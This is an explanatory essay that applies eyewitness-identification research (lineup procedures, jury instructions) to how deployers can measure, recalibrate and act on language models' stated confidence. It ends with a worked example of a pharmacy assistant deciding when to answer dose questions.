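How often a model searched was a useful clue to its accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 79% of the time without searching, 78% after one search and 35% after two. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 89%, 84% and 52%, and both GPT models also did worst after two searches. Models may search again because a question is hard or the first search failed, which is a simpler explanation than Kale's suggestion that unnecessary searching can do harm. If so, the number of searches is a reflector variable, like a witness's decision time, and a deployer can usually see it in the record of the exchange.

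Search did not remove the limit for the 288 questions about recent changes. The four models searched for most of them but got only 61% to 71% right. When Kale instead ran a Google search for every question and gave the model a summary of the top two results, accuracy rose to between 85% and 91%. Kale did not report calibration for these questions, so it is unclear whether a visitor could tell from a model's stated confidence that the page it had found was out of date.

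## When to change the procedure and when to discount the answer

Suppose a library tests its assistant and finds that only 70% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. The library can change how it runs the conversation, for example by asking for the percentage differently, or it can leave the conversation alone and treat a stated 90% as 70%. Wells argued for prevention in police work. Applied to AI, his argument would be that a deployer should first fix the factors it controls, then discount the model's answers for the factors it doesn't, since it can do nothing else about them.

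### Does the argument hold for deployers?

The police cannot improve a witness's view of a robbery, but a developer can improve a model by adding missing facts to its training data or, as Kalai and colleagues propose, by rewarding it for admitting ignorance. Such a change helps every deployer of the model. A single library has little influence over a developer, but it can switch to another model.

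A deployer can also use its test results to withhold the kinds of answer that are often wrong, so discounting can keep a mistake from reaching the user. In court, discounting comes too late to do that. Discounting should work better for models than for witnesses because the tests cover the same model that the deployer uses.

Another objection is that most wrong answers may come from gaps in the model's knowledge, in which case a better-designed conversation would remove few of them. The table compares effects from the earlier sections, in percentage points.

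| Change | Set by | Effect on accuracy | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the confidence request (11 models) | Deployer | None, as the answer comes first | Standard deviation of 8.7 |
| Estimating a score without answering (3 models) | Deployer | 1 or less | ECE 10 to 19 lower |
| Summary instead of conversation (Llama 3.1 8B) | Deployer | About 1 to 2 | Stated confidence 14 lower |
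| One persuasive objection (Llama 3.1 8B) | User | Lower | ECE of stated confidence 9 to 20 higher |
| Web search (4 models) | Deployer | 14 to 34 higher | ECE 7 to 17 higher |
| Logic puzzles instead of reading questions (Llama 3.1 70B) | User | 54 lower | Stated confidence 4 higher |
| o3 instead of Claude Haiku 3 on logic puzzles | Deployer | 68 higher | Stated confidence 15 higher |

These studies used different models and questions and varied the factors by different amounts, so the rows are not a ranking. But changes to wording and layout mostly affected confidence, while the large differences in accuracy came from the question, the search tool and the model. The objection is therefore right that rewording a request will hardly reduce wrong answers. It is weaker against the argument as a whole, because deployers also choose the model and the search tool.

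Changes that affect only confidence can still help users. In the earlier example of 200 questions, the model gave 70 wrong answers, 30 of them with 90% confidence. A better way of asking for confidence could not correct those 30 answers, but it might lower the model's stated confidence in them.

There is also a practical reason to settle the procedure first. If the library finds that answers given with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time and then rewords the request, it no longer knows how often such answers are right. So it should make even small changes before it measures accuracy. This determines the order of the work, but not how much the library should spend on each part.

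### Lineup recommendations and their counterparts

In 2020 Wells and five other psychologists published nine recommendations for identification procedures on behalf of the American Psychology-Law Society, four of which came from a 1998 version. According to the society's announcement on Newswise, one of the new recommendations is that police write down why they suspect someone before putting that person in a lineup. The table pairs each recommendation with a possible counterpart for language models.

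| For lineups | For a conversation with a model | Evidence from models |
|---|---|---|
| Interview the witness early, on video | Ask the user for missing details before answering | Weak: an old version of GPT-3.5 recognised ambiguous questions 57% of the time |
| Have written grounds for suspicion first | Accept only the types of question the model usually gets right | No direct test found, but a higher base rate raises the PPV |
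| Choose fillers so that the suspect does not stand out | Ask for several possible answers | Lower ECE in three models, but lower accuracy in two |
| Say that the culprit may not be present | Say that the model may decline to answer | Models withheld low-confidence answers in simple visual tasks |
| Use an officer who does not know the suspect | Keep the user's opinion out of the text when the model's answer is scored | ECE stayed below 10 points over five turns in one small model |
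| Record confidence immediately | Ask for confidence with the first answer and keep that figure | Later persuasion made stated confidence much less accurate |
| Film the whole procedure | Store the instructions, messages, web pages and model version | No direct test found, but measurement depends on such records |
| Do not repeat a lineup with the same witness and suspect | Put a repeated question to a fresh copy of the model | With no new information, Gemma 3 12B never changed an answer it could see |
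| Avoid showing the suspect alone | Ask "Who won?" instead of "Did Sugeno win?" | No direct test found |

Some of these recommendations improve accuracy less than one might expect. *Nationwide Survey of Policies and Practices in Eyewitness Identification* (Amendola, Valdovinos Olson and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2014 meta-analysis by Clark and colleagues, which found that warning witnesses that the culprit may not be present made them more reluctant to choose anyone but did not improve discriminability. The large benefit in Cutler and colleagues' experiment may therefore be unusual. The warning is still worthwhile if convicting an innocent person is worse than missing a guilty one. Similarly, telling a model that it may decline to answer could reduce its wrong answers without making it better at recognizing which answers are wrong.

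Blind administration also has a drawback. Amendola and colleagues note that an officer who knows which person is the suspect can sometimes make identifications more accurate, because it is easier to steer a witness towards a guilty suspect than an innocent one. But the identification then partly repeats what the police already believed, and a court should not count it as separate evidence. Likewise, a model may give the right answer because the user hinted at it, but its agreement then adds little evidence for what the user already thought.

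Recording a model's confidence immediately after it answers keeps the user's later objections from changing the figure, but having just answered can still affect it. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, models were better calibrated when they estimated their scores without answering. A deployer could collect both figures, using the estimates made without answering to compare types of question and those made after answering to compare single answers. The 2020 recommendations also include recording a witness's confidence when she picks nobody, so a deployer following them would record a model's confidence even when it declines to answer.

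### Recalibrating by subject

A deployer can recalibrate a model's confidence by testing the model on questions with known answers and replacing each stated confidence level with the percentage of answers at that level that were right. If the deployer pools all subjects, every 90% answer gets the same correction. Recalibrating each subject separately can also help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

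In the earlier example, a model states 90% every time but gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and only 40 of 100 hard ones. A single correction would change every 90% to 65% and leave the AUROC at 0.5. Separate corrections would give 90% for the easy subject and 40% for the hard one, raising the AUROC to about 0.77 without changing the model itself. MTCal similarly learns a separate correction for each turn of a conversation.

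Within each subject, the right and wrong answers in this example still have the same figure. The correction also needs many checked answers. With ten subjects, five levels of confidence and 100 answers for each combination, the deployer would need 5,000. With fewer, some of the corrections will mostly reflect chance. The deployer also needs a way to identify the subject of a new question, and a question about a rare medicine may look like one about a common medicine.

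### Withholding uncertain answers

Police can treat a hesitant identification as no identification. Amendola and colleagues illustrate this with the case of Ronald Cotton, who spent more than ten years in prison for a rape another man committed. When the victim, Jennifer Thompson, first picked his photograph, she said "I think this is the guy", and became more certain only after the detective pressed her. At the trial she was "absolutely sure". Under the procedure Amendola and colleagues describe, the police would take her first statement and treat it as a non-identification if her confidence fell below a level set in advance, perhaps 80–90%.

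A deployer can set such a level for a model by comparing the costs of mistakes. If a right answer is worth one point, a wrong answer costs k points and declining to answer is worth nothing, answering pays off only when

probability of being right > k / (k + 1)

Ghosh and colleagues offered their models a bet in which k was 2, so the threshold was two thirds. If a wrong answer does 49 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is 98%.

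The deployer should apply the threshold to the recalibrated figure. In the example with easy and hard questions, a threshold of 80% on the model's own figure would let through all 200 answers, including 70 wrong ones. After recalibration by subject, it would let through only the answers to easy questions, ten of which are wrong. Users would lose the 40 right answers to hard questions.

The loss is greater when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones poorly. In the earlier example of 200 questions, withholding the 100 answers with 60% confidence would remove 60 right answers along with 40 wrong ones, and would raise accuracy among the rest only from 65% to 70%.

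### Warnings and the New Jersey instruction

A deployer can also show every answer and warn users to be careful, as a judge may warn a jury about eyewitnesses. In 2012 New Jersey adopted a long instruction for jurors that explains how memory works and how lineups can go wrong. Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, tested whether the instruction helps jurors tell good identifications from bad ones.

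In one study, 335 people watched a 30-to-40-minute video of a mock trial. The defendant was accused of robbing and killing a shop cashier, and the case depended on one witness, who had picked him from a photo lineup. In one version, the police ran the lineup well: the officer did not know who the suspect was, warned the witness that the culprit might be absent and showed her eight photographs. In the other, the officer knew the suspect, gave no warning, showed only five photographs and confirmed her choice afterwards. The judge read either the New Jersey instruction or a much shorter one from Florida that does not explain these problems.

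| Instruction | Guilty verdicts, badly run lineup | Guilty verdicts, well-run lineup |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (Florida) | 23% | 26% |
| New Jersey | 9% | 12% |

The New Jersey instruction made jurors more sceptical, cutting guilty verdicts by more than half, but the drop was 14 percentage points for both versions of the lineup. The two versions differed in ten ways, and the New Jersey instruction explained why several of those differences matter, yet jurors hardly distinguished between the versions under either instruction. With only 80 to 88 jurors in each group, however, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement in their judgment.

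The result may also depend on how jurors receive the information. The New Jersey instruction took about 15 minutes to read, compared with five for the standard one, and Papailiou and colleagues suggest that jurors may have taken such a long warning from a judge as a hint to distrust the witness. They cite an experiment by Pawlenko and colleagues in which 24 slides about eyewitness evidence helped mock jurors tell strong evidence from weak. With the slides, 55% convicted on strong evidence and 16% on weak evidence, while with standard instructions about 30% convicted in either case. But the researchers presented the slides before the trial materials, which would be hard to arrange in a real court.

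Expert witnesses have had similar trouble. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* cites a review of 12 studies from before 1995, in which expert testimony made jurors more sceptical in ten. In eight of the 12, the reviewers could also judge whether it made jurors more sensitive to the quality of the evidence, and it did so in only two.

Papailiou and colleagues suggest that judges could read jurors a warning only when the police had run the lineup badly. If the verdicts in their experiment carried over, jurors would convict in 9% of the cases with a bad lineup and 26% of those with a good one. The difference would come from the judge's decision about when to warn, so the policy would help only if judges can recognise a bad lineup. A deployer could similarly warn users only about subjects on which its tests show the model is unreliable.

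A general warning about AI seems to have an effect like that of the New Jersey instruction. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed 500 American adults five health conversations with a chatbot. Some saw only a standard disclaimer, and the others first read cards explaining particular risks. The cards lowered average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, but they did not make people more confident about deciding when to use AI (3.85, compared with 3.97 for the others). The scepticism was not completely general, because the cards made people less inclined to prefer AI to a search engine for medical questions but hardly affected its appeal for companionship. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the cards helped people recognise wrong answers.

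### How users respond to a model's confidence

A confidence figure, unlike a general warning, can differ from one answer to the next. Users benefit only if they notice the difference and interpret it correctly.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked participants to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. Participants could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones by reading the models' ordinary explanations. Their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting mistakes.

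In a second experiment, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and participants adjusted their estimates accordingly. When the researchers looked only at cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

However, the participants' own answers did not improve. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, and when they rejected a model's answer, their own answer was right only 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps most when the user has a better source to consult. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all of which are now old.

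Showing people a confidence figure that is too high can do harm. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, had people answer reasoning questions, showed them a model's answer and let them revise their own. Seeing the model's answer raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points. But their overconfidence, initially about 4 points, rose by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 when they also saw the model's confidence. Seeing the model's confidence did not significantly improve accuracy further. The models were themselves overconfident, so the experiment doesn't show what effect a recalibrated figure would have had.

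Other users may barely react to the figure. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American adults a single chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers had a confidence indicator, which was a percentage such as "85%" or "30%", a label or a sentence. People who saw high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those who saw low confidence rated it at 3.62. The researchers assigned high or low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, so the experiment measured how people react to confidence, not whether accurate confidence helps them. When people learned that an answer was wrong, their trust fell more if the chatbot had shown high confidence.

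A small reaction is understandable if users don't know what the figure means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users. Some thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was right, and others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One person thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked its answer, a belief that would give a customer no reason to check it again.

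An AI system's certainty also seems to have a modest effect on people's confidence in their own decisions. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when an AI system was very certain and about 5.6 when it was not. Explaining the system's uncertainty made no difference.

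Together, these experiments suggest that a deployer should not rely on low percentages to keep users from acting on bad answers. When a mistake would be dangerous, withholding the answer is safer.

### A pharmacy assistant

Suppose a pharmacy's website has an assistant that answers customers' questions about medicines and shows a confidence figure with each answer. A customer asks for the usual starting dose of labetalol, a medicine for high blood pressure. Warren and colleagues used this question in their experiment, where the right answer was 100 mg twice a day and the wrong answer shown to some participants was 500 mg. The pharmacy can sort the factors that affect the assistant's answer and its confidence as follows.

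| Factor | For the pharmacy | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | System variable | Compare models on real customers' questions |
| Sources the assistant can search | System variable | Limit them to approved medicine leaflets |
| Wording of the confidence request | System variable | Test several, then keep one |
| Missing details, such as other medicines | Partly both | Ask for them, or refer the customer to a pharmacist |
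| Customer's objection to the answer | Estimator variable for later confidence | Keep the first figure and put the question to a fresh copy |
| Model's knowledge of a rare medicine | Estimator variable | Measure accuracy by type of question |
| Withdrawal of the model by its developer | Estimator variable | Test the replacement before switching |

The pharmacy should start with the system variables. If the assistant answers from the labetalol leaflet, the dose no longer has to come from the model's memory, although the assistant could still misread the leaflet or open the wrong one. Once the pharmacy has chosen the model, the sources and the wording, it can test the whole assistant on questions its pharmacists have already answered.

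Suppose the assistant gives 150 answers about storing medicines and 150 about doses, all with at least 90% confidence, and 141 in each group are right. The recalibrated figure is 94% for both. The pharmacy judges that a wrong answer about storage does four times as much harm as a right one does good, which gives a threshold of 80%. The assistant can therefore answer storage questions. It could explain the 94% by adding "In our tests, 94 out of 100 answers like this were right."

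For doses, the pharmacy decides that a mistake is 49 times as bad, so the threshold is 98%. The labetalol answer falls below it, even though it has the same figure as an answer about storage. The assistant should show the customer the relevant passage of the leaflet and refer him to a pharmacist, rather than give its own answer with a warning, because people in Warren and colleagues' experiment rated low-confidence answers almost as accurate as high-confidence ones.

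The pharmacy could let the assistant answer questions about doses if it had good evidence that the assistant had improved enough. An assistant that is right 98% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 150 test questions in a row right, so the pharmacy would need about 150 answers without a mistake before it could be reasonably sure that the assistant's accuracy was above 98%.

If a customer replies that his neighbour takes 500 mg, the assistant should pass the message to a pharmacist instead of revising its confidence. The neighbour may be on a higher dose after months of treatment, the customer may have misheard, or he may be asking about his own prescription, which the pharmacist can check.
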